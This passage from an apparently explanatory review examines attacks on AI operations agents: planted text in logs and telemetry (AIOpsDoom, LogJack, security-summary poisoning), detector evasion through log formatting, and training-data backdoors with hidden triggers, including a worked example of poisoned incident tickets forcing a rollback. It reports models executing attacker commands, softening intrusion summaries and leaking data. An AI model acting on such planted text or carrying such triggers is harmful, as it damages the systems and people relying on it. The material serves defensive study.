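| PromptShields | Microsoft, commercial | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta, open model | 100% |
| DataSentinel | Research method | 85% |

The detectors didn't wrongly flag any clean text. For PromptShields and Prompt Guard 2, this means little, because they didn't flag anything at all.

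Pasquini and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Prompt-injection detectors look for text meant to replace the model's task, but AIOpsDoom's messages fit the task the agent already has. PromptShields and Prompt Guard 2 were also trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks different from log entries. Koetzle and Pasquini add that the detectors aren't necessarily broken, since this attack is unlike those they were trained to recognise.

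The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends treating telemetry as data and keeping it separate from instructions. This should help against log entries that contain commands for the agent, but less against a false diagnosis, which can mislead the agent even when treated purely as evidence. Pasquini and colleagues therefore chose to remove the outsider's text altogether.

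### How AIOpsShield removes the message

Their defence, AIOpsShield, assumes that a program produces a limited set of telemetry entries that its developers can identify in advance. It also assumes that most entries have a regular structure, so software can separate fixed wording from the parts that change, and that an agent can usually diagnose a fault without reading text from users.

To set up the shield, the defender first runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer on their own application. Instead of an attacker's message, the fuzzer sends a canary, which is a unique string that shouldn't appear anywhere else. The defender can also add parts of the application that the crawler missed.

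AIOpsShield then searches all logs, metrics and traces for the canary, including altered forms such as a lowercase version. If the canary appears as the username in a log entry, outsiders can control that field, so AIOpsShield marks the username as untrusted but not the time or the error code.

AIOpsShield then creates a template for each kind of entry. For structured records, ordinary code can identify the fields. For less regular log messages, a language model writes a pattern that matches the fixed words and extracts the changing parts. AIOpsShield tests this pattern on five versions of the entry, with random characters in place of the canary, and has the model try again if the pattern fails. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend checking the templates by hand.

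Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks telemetry before the agent receives it. When an entry matches a template, it replaces each untrusted part with a neutral label. In the bicycle-parts shop, if an attacker had entered a long false diagnosis as a username, the log entry would say that "User 12" is not registered. The entry would still show that a login failed, but it would no longer contain the attacker's message.

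The same text always receives the same label, so if "User 12" appears in 400 failed logins, the agent can tell that all 400 attempts used the same name. Engineers can still read the original logs.

AIOpsShield created 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks from their main experiment, and none succeeded.

The researchers also tested whether the shield made agents worse at their normal work. With no attack under way, Flash with GPT-4.1 attempted 12 tasks three times each, with and without the shield. It solved about half in both conditions, with one more failure when the shield was on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

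This is encouraging, but the test was limited. All 12 tasks involved either a misconfigured network port or a missing database user. The agent failed every attempt at five of the tasks even without the shield, so those tasks couldn't reveal any loss of performance. These five included all three tasks labelled "analysis", so the test provides little evidence about whether removing user text makes it harder to find the cause of a fault.

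### Text that the shield doesn't recognise

AIOpsShield protects only against text that reaches the agent through an entry with a working template. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have an advantage because they can read the application's source code and an outsider usually can't. By reading that code, a company could find many entry points that automated testing missed.

However, the successful defence test doesn't show how complete the automated coverage is. AIOpsDoom and AIOpsShield use the same crawler and fuzzer, so they are likely to miss the same things. For example, the fuzzer changes only the top level of structured data. If an application logged a value from a deeper level, neither the canary nor AIOpsDoom's message would reach it. A different attacker might put a message there, and the shield would have no template for it. A stronger test would let independent attackers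 look for gaps after the defender had set up the shield.

Coverage can also become outdated. Suppose release 43 of the shop's checkout service starts recording the delivery instructions of customers whose payments fail. AIOpsShield wouldn't recognise the new entry unless the shop updated its templates. Repeating the setup before each release would reduce this risk but slow releases. The shop could also withhold any entry that didn't match a known template, but then the agent might miss the first signs of a new fault.

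Even a correct template may not handle every entry. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure the shield can use, and that they can't guarantee the patterns will work on all input.

### False telemetry from inside the system

An attacker who has already broken into one internal service may not need to send text through a public page. If they control the shop's search service, they can make it report a false fault directly. The canary wouldn't have marked that text as untrusted, because it didn't come from a visitor, so AIOpsShield would probably pass it to the agent unchanged.

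This lies outside the threat model that Pasquini and colleagues set for AIOpsShield. They say it can't defend against attackers who poison the agent's other inputs or install a malicious tool, and they recommend combining it with other defences. But a false report from the search service could still lead the agent to downgrade the checkout service.

False telemetry can mislead an agent even without a written explanation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that helps programmers choose software libraries. An attacker reports failures for secure libraries and successes for a malicious one, so the agent recommends the malicious one. Replacing usernames and other text with neutral labels wouldn't stop this attack, because the agent would still see the false success and failure reports.

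The same paper proposes comparing the events a program sent with those the monitoring system received, and looking for a single source that accounts for an unusual share of the results. The first check could reveal that someone had altered a report on its way to the monitoring system, but it wouldn't help if a compromised service had sent a false report. The second might help in that case, but a real fault in one service can also produce most of the errors.

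AIOpsShield would also leave measurements such as response times unchanged, so it wouldn't stop an outsider from trying to trigger an automatic rollback with slow searches.

### Faults that depend on the user's text

Sometimes the text that AIOpsShield hides is the cause of the fault. Suppose the shop's checkout service crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. The original log would show failures for O'Brien, O'Neill and D'Angelo, so the pattern would be fairly easy to see. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see three numbered users instead of those surnames, and might blame the database or the latest release.

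A more selective shield could describe the hidden text without showing it, for example by reporting that a name contained seven characters and an apostrophe. That would reveal the pattern in this case while making it difficult to pass a false diagnosis to the agent. But the shop's engineers would have to predict which features might matter, and some faults depend on an exact word or combination of characters.

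The difficulty is greater when an agent investigates attacks instead of ordinary faults. Pasquini and colleagues expect their technique to work against AI systems in security operations centres, where staff monitor a company's networks for intrusions. There, an outsider's text may be the most important evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud logs record the names of requested files and the identification text a visitor's software sends, exactly as the visitor supplied them. An investigator may need that text to recognise an attack or connect it to an earlier one.

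AIOpsShield keeps the original logs, so an engineer could still find the apostrophe or study the intruder's requests. The agent couldn't resolve these cases alone unless the company restored its access to the text, which would give attackers another chance to mislead it.

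## LogJack: how different models respond to poisoned cloud logs

Pasquini and colleagues tested AIOpsDoom on only two models, both from OpenAI, so their results provide little evidence about how much an agent's resistance depends on its model. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models from seven companies on the same poisoned cloud logs. When the agent was free to make repairs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

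### Attack texts in AWS records

Shah wrote 42 texts, 32 with an attack and 10 as harmless controls, and stored them as real AWS resources among realistic material. The texts imitated application logs, error reports, software build output, records of account activity, and logs from small programs that run on demand.

The attacks were designed to make the agent grant extra permissions, copy data out, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code. In one, the log entry contains a notice that a login service lacks a permission, a reference to a made-up procedure called "SOP-2847", and a command that attaches very broad permissions to a production account. Nothing in the entry instructs the agent to ignore its instructions.

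Unlike AIOpsDoom, LogJack doesn't test whether an outsider could get the texts into the records, because Shah put them there directly. Shah argues that any user who causes an error could insert text, since applications often log the input that caused it. That is plausible for application logs, but an outsider would usually need some influence over a build's code or packages to change its output. Outsiders also tend to control only one field of a log entry, while LogJack's published examples read like complete entries from the company's own software.

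The agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's test software intercepted every command before it ran and ended the trial at the first one it classed as dangerous, such as changing permissions, reading credentials or deleting data.

Each model received every text five times under each of three instructions. The "active" instruction said the agent could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" one added that it should report its findings and not apply fixes, and the "encouraged" one told it to apply any fix it found. This gave each model 160 attack trials and 50 control trials per instruction.

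### Planted commands and other dangerous commands

Shah's hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The influence rate counts any dangerous command, including those the agent devised itself. The table shows the results under the active instruction.

| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on controls | Attacks the model noticed |
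|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

The hijack rate alone makes some models look safer than they were. Devstral 2 ran the exact planted command in only 15.6% of trials but issued some dangerous command in 57.5%. A differently worded command may still give an attacker the wider permissions they want.

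Ending trials early is more likely to have lowered the hijack rate than the influence rate, because a trial that ended at a dangerous command had already counted as influenced. Shah, however, describes the influence rate as a lower bound because of the early stopping. Sonnet 4.6 issued a dangerous command of its own in 31 trials, and it might have run the planted one later in some of them. Its 0% hijack rate is more reliable for the other 129 trials, in which it issued no dangerous command.

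GPT-4o's hijack rate in LogJack was 52.5%, well below the 96% success rate that Pasquini and colleagues measured for the same model family. They counted a harmful recommendation as a success, whereas LogJack requires an exact command. Their attack, AIOpsDoom, also produced real errors that fitted its false diagnosis.

Both experiments suggest that planted text works better when it resembles ordinary operations material. GPT-4o resisted an attack marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials, but ran the command attributed to SOP-2847 five times out of five. Devstral 2 ran a command that granted permissions in all five trials, and justified it by saying the logs documented the resolution.

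### Dangerous commands without an attack

Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of control trials, so its influence rate doesn't show any effect of the attacks. Its hijack rate does show an effect, because in 14 trials Opus ran the attacker's command word for word, and it is unlikely to have got that wording from anywhere but the attack.

Some of the controls were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs engineers had already made. Shah included them to test whether agents would repeat old commands. An agent that does so is a hazard even without an attacker. In the bicycle-parts shop, it might read an old incident report and reinstall the release that fixed last year's fault.

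Sonnet 4.6 shows the opposite pattern, with dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and none of its 50 control trials. It never ran a planted command, but something in the attack texts evidently affected it. The cause may not have been the planted commands, because the attack texts and controls also described different faults. A log entry about a missing permission can prompt a model to change permissions even without a planted command. A stricter control would repeat each attack text with only the planted command removed.

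Shah's software also identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text, and Shah didn't validate those patterns. Some of Sonnet's commands may have been reasonable steps in investigating the attack it had noticed.

### Noticing an attack and refusing to act

Shah concludes from the Claude results that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. This is probably right, but the totals don't prove it. Sonnet 4.6 failed to detect the attack in 45 trials and issued dangerous commands in 31, so it may have missed the attack in all 31. The same is possible for Opus 4.6, which missed the attack in 32 trials and issued dangerous commands in 25.

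One case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro provides better evidence. The model identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address to which the command would have sent data. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting, so it still acted on the attacker's account of what needed fixing.

A model can also avoid dangerous commands without detecting the attack. Qwen3 Coder Next issued no dangerous command in about 94 attack trials but detected only 14 attacks in all, so in at least 80 of those trials it did nothing dangerous but also raised no alarm. It may have chosen a different repair or only reported what it found.

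Detecting a poisoned log means judging where its text came from and what it is for. Whether a model acts on that text also depends on factors such as whether the proposed repair seems to fit the fault and how readily the model runs commands. A model that gives good warnings could therefore still make bad repairs, so a company choosing a model for its operations agent would need to test what the agent does.

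### Telling the agent not to make repairs

Under the passive instruction, Llama's hijack rate fell from 86.2% to 30.0%. The rate fell to 1.9% for Gemini, 0.6% for both Opus 4.6 and Qwen, and zero for the other four models. No model issued a dangerous command on the harmless controls.

That is a large effect for two added sentences, but the agents could still run commands. Llama's 30% shows why an instruction is a poor substitute for removing a permission. In seven of 30 passive trials, Llama ran commands that would have given the attacker control of the machine or executed the attacker's code.

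The encouraged instruction mostly had the opposite effect. GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 28 of 30 attempts, up from 22 under the active instruction, and Kimi K2.5 did so in nine, up from five. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, which Shah doesn't explain. Neither Claude model ran the attacker's code under any instruction.

LogJack counts only commands, so it doesn't show what the passive agents wrote in their reports. An agent could obey the instruction and still recommend the planted repair to an engineer, who might then carry it out.

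### Filters that miss attacks in logs

Shah also ran the records through commercial and open-source prompt injection filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack texts, the one containing "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google Cloud's Model Armor flagged none. ProtectAI's open-source filter caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless control. AWS's filter has no score because it doesn't inspect the results of an agent's tools.

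According to Shah, the filters detected the same texts once the log formatting was removed. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the attacks look like ordinary records. Pasquini and colleagues had explained in much the same way why detectors missed AIOpsDoom's messages. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that bypasses of its safety filters fall outside its reward programme for security flaws.

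### What repeated attempts add

A low success rate may not protect an agent if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Opus 4.6, p is 8.8%, so an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 84% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. LogJack gives good reason to doubt this, since GPT-4o resisted one text in all five trials and followed another in all five. Opus's 14 hijacks could have come from as few as three of the 32 texts, since each was tried five times. Shah's 95% confidence interval for Opus, from 4.9% to 14.2%, is probably too narrow because it treats 160 trials of 32 texts as 160 independent observations.

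Suppose a model always obeyed three of the 32 texts and never obeyed the other 29. Its average hijack rate would be 9.4%, close to Opus's. An attacker who picked one text at random and sent it twenty times would succeed only 9.4% of the time, because repeating a text would not change the result. An attacker who sent twenty different texts would succeed about 96% of the time.

Results for an older model fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that tests by the security firm Gray Swan broke through that model's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Some test scenarios were presumably much harder than others, so many later attempts had little chance of succeeding.

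An attacker's failures can also alert the defenders. Suppose an agent based on Opus 4.6 raised a warning after 80% of failed attempts, and engineers cut the attacker off at the first warning. The attacker's overall chance of success would be about 11%, however many attempts they planned. But cutting the attacker off works only if someone reads the warnings and can identify the attacker, who may be sending requests from many addresses.

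### False summaries in security operations

The attacks in LogJack try to make the agent act. An intruder may instead want no one to respond, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested planted text with that aim on an AI assistant for staff in security operations centres. The assistant used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to read synthetic logs of attacks such as password guessing, and it had no tools.

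GPT-4o-mini had to label each log entry as malicious or harmless, summarise it, or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang added one of four kinds of text to a field an outsider could control. The table shows how often each kind succeeded on 120 malicious entries when the model had no special defence.

| Planted text | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
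| False note from a security administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| False end of the log, followed by a harmless verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Summarising was the most vulnerable task on average, at 38% against 21% for each of the others. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted a summary as a successful attack if it omitted or softened the intrusion, but counted a recommendation only if it favoured doing nothing. The disguised orders caused no failures, however, so the failed summaries did not simply reflect a general weakness in describing intrusions.

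The false end of the log worked 96% of the time, but none of the summaries explicitly labelled the entry as harmless under the researchers' separate measure. Software that checked summaries only for such labels would have missed the problem. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted the assistant to fixed templates, the same attack still worked in 38% of summaries and 10% of recommendations.

These percentages can't be compared with LogJack's because the models, tasks and attackers' goals differ. But they matter even for read-only operations agents, because engineers rely on the agents' summaries. The study included no human analysts, so the effect on real staff is unknown.

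Some investigating agents monitor decoys meant to attract intruders, which can expose the agents to hostile text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes a prototype that watches a fake storage area and reports on anyone who touches it. If the fake area accepts files, intruders can choose filenames for the agent to read. According to the paper, the prototype still lacks the protection its designers consider necessary for real use.

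### Injection tests of newer models

Developers have since released models that resist prompt injection much better in the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against Astra in an internal evaluation, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses in other models. In an earlier OpenAI comparison, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in 13%. This makes GPT-Red a strong test, but OpenAI also used this kind of automated attacker in Astra's training, so the score may overstate Astra's resistance to unfamiliar methods.

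Gray Swan's external test produced a less favorable result. Within 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks covered coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes lower rates from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test: 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The same results put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, not 27.0%, so the two developers evidently used different versions or settings of the test. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't establish which model is more resistant.

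Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. That could limit the damage when it accepts a false diagnosis.

However, a company may choose a cheaper model for its operations agent, especially if the agent investigates every alert. Anthropic's budget model, Haiku 5.5, was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen, which an agent that reads logs as text may never need to do.

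None of these published results measures how an agent diagnoses an outage from poisoned telemetry. OpenAI says Astra's external test covered coding, tool use and computer use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 web-browsing scenarios. Coding and tool-use tests are probably the closest to operations work, since both can involve running commands based on text from strangers.

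The definition of an attack may matter more than the setting. OpenAI describes indirect injection as an attempt to redirect an agent beyond what its user asked for. If a shop asks its agent to end the payment errors, a rollback to release 39 looks like the repair it asked for. A model could therefore become very good at rejecting instructions outside its task and still choose the wrong release.

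## Poisoned training data: experiments with hidden triggers in models and agents

Unlike false telemetry, poisoned training data usually affects the model long before the attack. A backdoored operations agent could handle ordinary incidents well for months, then choose the repair the attacker wants as soon as it reads a particular phrase. The phrase wouldn't have to contain an instruction or a false diagnosis, so a filter or a cautious model might find nothing in it to reject.

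### How a harmful repair enters the training data

In pretraining, a developer trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a smaller set of examples of the work it should do. Some companies also train agents on records of earlier runs by the same agent or a stronger one.

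Poisoning pretraining data requires the least access, because anyone can publish a web page. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. But the attacker can't choose which pages a developer keeps or how the developer trains the model afterwards.

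To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker has to supply some of the examples, perhaps as a contractor or by publishing a dataset that others download. They could also fine-tune a model themselves and upload it to a public repository.

Suppose the bicycle-parts shop downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on 4,000 old incident tickets, each describing a fault and the repair that fixed it. A contractor who can edit the archive adds 100 tickets that contain the phrase "stale basket ledger" and give rolling back to release 39 as the repair. Nobody at the shop uses that phrase, so it doesn't appear in the tests, and the agent does well. Later, an accomplice causes some errors and searches the website for "stale basket ledger". The website logs the failed search, the agent reads the log, and the phrase alone makes it choose to roll back to release 39.

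An outsider couldn't easily plant those tickets through the website, because a customer can put a strange phrase in a complaint but an engineer decides which repair to record beside it. Training the agent on its own past runs would remove this obstacle. If a false diagnosis leads the agent to reinstall release 39 even once, the record of that run will contain both the attacker's phrase and the repair the attacker wanted.

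The attacker could make the repair look successful. Their own requests caused the errors, so they can stop sending those requests once release 39 is running, and the alert will clear. A company that trained its agent only on successful runs would then include this one in the training data. This is an inference, although an experiment described below tested a similar route with web and customer-service agents.

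False success reports can also teach an agent a bad habit without any planted text. In the malicious-library example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, the coding agent relies on success statistics, so correcting the falsified records might be enough to fix its behavior. If a company had fine-tuned the model on those records, it would also have to retrain or replace the model.

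The same paper describes a hypothetical attacker who compromises a data source for automated fine-tuning and adds examples that reward the agent for bypassing a safety filter when certain keywords appear. The updated model then goes into service without anyone reviewing the change. Both examples are illustrations in an argument for better monitoring, not experiments.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

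Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model, however much text it trains on. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

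The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In their main comparison, each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest read over 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

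Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. If a model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the text's perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

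Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. If this holds for operations agents, the shop couldn't counteract the contractor's 100 poisoned tickets by adding thousands of clean ones.

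Producing gibberish is far simpler than making a harmful tool call, though, because almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish. To perform a harmful rollback, an agent must choose an existing tool, name the right service and release, and write the command in a form its software accepts. Models usually learn these formats after pretraining, so a backdoor planted in pretraining must carry over to a kind of work the model learns only later.

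Souly and colleagues didn't test backdoors that trigger harmful actions, or whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. They did find that a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

### From gibberish to a working command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the harder case, in which only the pretraining data is poisoned. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands. This later training included examples of tool use, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving command-line tasks.

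The planted command downloads a script from a fixed web address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so this backdoor is more durable than one that always reinstalls release 39, which the shop could defeat by deleting that release.

Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned data in two forms. Demonstrations imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as runbooks and forum answers, that stated the link between trigger and command. They also compared a rare trigger, a row of ten unusual full stops, with an ordinary one, any file path containing "anthropic". An attacker would have to place the rare string where the agent would read it, but the file path could already be on the target's computers.

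The table shows how often agents trained on declarations wrote the harmful command when the trigger was present.

| Model size | Ordinary path, one attempt | Ordinary path, at least once in 32 | Rare string, one attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

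Demonstrations were much less effective. Given 32 attempts at each request, the largest model wrote the command at least once for only 3.2% of requests, even with the ordinary path.

The paper's headline figure of roughly 92% allows 32 attempts per request, so the one-attempt figure is a better guide to a single incident at the shop. An attacker who could keep causing incidents would get more attempts, but as with LogJack, repetition might help less than the one-attempt figure suggests. With the rare string, 10.5% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with about 44% if the attempts had been independent.

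The test requests may also partly explain the difference between the two triggers. The requests with ordinary paths asked for help setting up systems, and one mentioned a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded download requests from these. A backdoor may therefore work better when the harmful action fits the task, such as a rollback in response to a burst of failed payments.

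Poisoned agents matched clean ones on ordinary tests and wrote the harmful command in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent. A company that tested only the agent's normal work would have no reason to suspect the poisoning.

The attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor, roughly 500,000 short ones at the 0.1% rate. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger and the largest model, the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a backdoor that makes an agent act is harder to plant than one that only disrupts text.

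Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is a projection, because the largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

### Poisoned records of agents at work

An attacker who can reach an agent's fine-tuning data needs much less poisoned data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. They tested three threat models: an attacker who supplies poisoned traces, one who publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and one who poisons the websites or tools an agent uses while a company collects traces from it.

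One set of tests used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and another used WebArena, in which agents carry out tasks on websites. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send private information to the attacker's server. In one published example, the trigger is a harmless-looking privacy notice attached to a customer's record.

For the first threat model, the researchers added poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones from the retail tests. With 40 poisoned traces, the agent never leaked data. With 80, it leaked data in 1% of tasks, and with 100, in 97%. In the web tests, 225 poisoned traces among about 45,000 were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 produced a leak in 99.1% of tasks. Because the increases are so steep, removing only some of the poisoned traces could sometimes stop an attack, but a defender wouldn't know how many had to be removed.

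The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning also made them perform better than the original model, so a company could mistake a compromised agent for a successful upgrade.

The attack was easier to hide because leaking data took one extra step and didn't interfere with the user's task. When Boisvert and colleagues trained the web agent to visit the attacker's site instead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A harmful rollback could be even harder to notice than a leak. If release 42 caused the shop's payment errors, returning to release 39 would end them, and the rollback the attacker wanted would count as a successful repair.

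The wording of the trigger also mattered. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger that resembled ordinary accessibility text worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random request and session codes of the same length worked in only 8.4%. The shop's contractor used ordinary words in an unusual combination, which was probably a good choice.

In the third threat model, the attacker needs no access to the training set. Companies often have a powerful "teacher" model carry out tasks, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the resulting traces. Boisvert and colleagues placed a prompt injection in a tool's output or a web page. When the teacher followed it, the harmful action became part of the student's training data. In the web tests, the traces also had to pass through two more stages, where models labelled and ranked them.

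With 200 poisoned traces (5% of the data), the customer-service student leaked information in every task where it encountered the same injection. With 1,242 poisoned traces (2.3%), the web student did so in about 92% of tasks.

These students had learned to obey text that already contained an instruction, so Boisvert and colleagues checked how often the injection worked without the poisoned training. It worked 17% of the time in the customer-service tests and 41% of the time in the web tests. The poisoned training made an existing weakness much worse, but the trigger was still an open command, which a filter is more likely to catch than a privacy notice.

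### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Concern about persistent backdoors grew after *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when a cue, such as the year in the developer's instructions, suggested that the model was in real use. The harmful behaviour could survive further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and training on inputs designed to provoke it could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so their work did not show how easily an outsider could create one.

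Boisvert and colleagues found similar persistence in agents. For their second threat model, they fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples. The customer-service backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time, and the web backdoor worked every time, even though the clean web examples came from the same dataset that the researchers had originally poisoned. But poisoned traces had made up 25% to 50% of the earlier training data, far more than most attackers could supply, and this high share may have made the backdoors unusually hard to remove.

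The researchers also gave a model whose training data was only 5% poisoned three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the trigger never appeared, so nothing in this training discouraged the harmful behaviour.

In *Kerkoporta* (2026), an attacker fine-tunes a coding agent to make a harmful tool call when a trigger appears in a tool's result, then uses reinforcement learning to restore the agent's normal performance before releasing it. A user who later asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes in some code could unknowingly lead it to a file containing the trigger.

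Training aimed specifically at backdoors has produced better results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for companies that don't know the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

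The 115 experiments used agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the harmful actions included transferring money and deleting files. When the defender planted a second backdoor, it erased the original in about 56% of cases. In some of the remaining cases the original attack survived, and in others the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's planted action. After the defender removed the second backdoor, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

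This may work better than ordinary clean training because it teaches the model not to act on a trigger, which clean examples never do. It worked less well when the attacker had planted several backdoors, with the first step removing only about 36% of them. Even after the treatment had stopped the harmful action, the model's internal activity showed signs that it still detected the original trigger.

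The shop couldn't yet rely on this method. Huang and colleagues tested it on one fairly small model in one simulated environment, against backdoors that the attacker hadn't designed to resist removal. The researchers planted every backdoor through fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would remove one learned in pretraining.

### Finding a backdoor before it is used

A company could try to filter poisoned examples before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four models that developers use to screen text for harmful content. The table shows the share of poisoned traces each one caught, followed by the share of clean traces it wrongly flagged.

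| Filter | Supplied traces, web | Supplied traces, customer service | Poisoned environment, web | Poisoned environment, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

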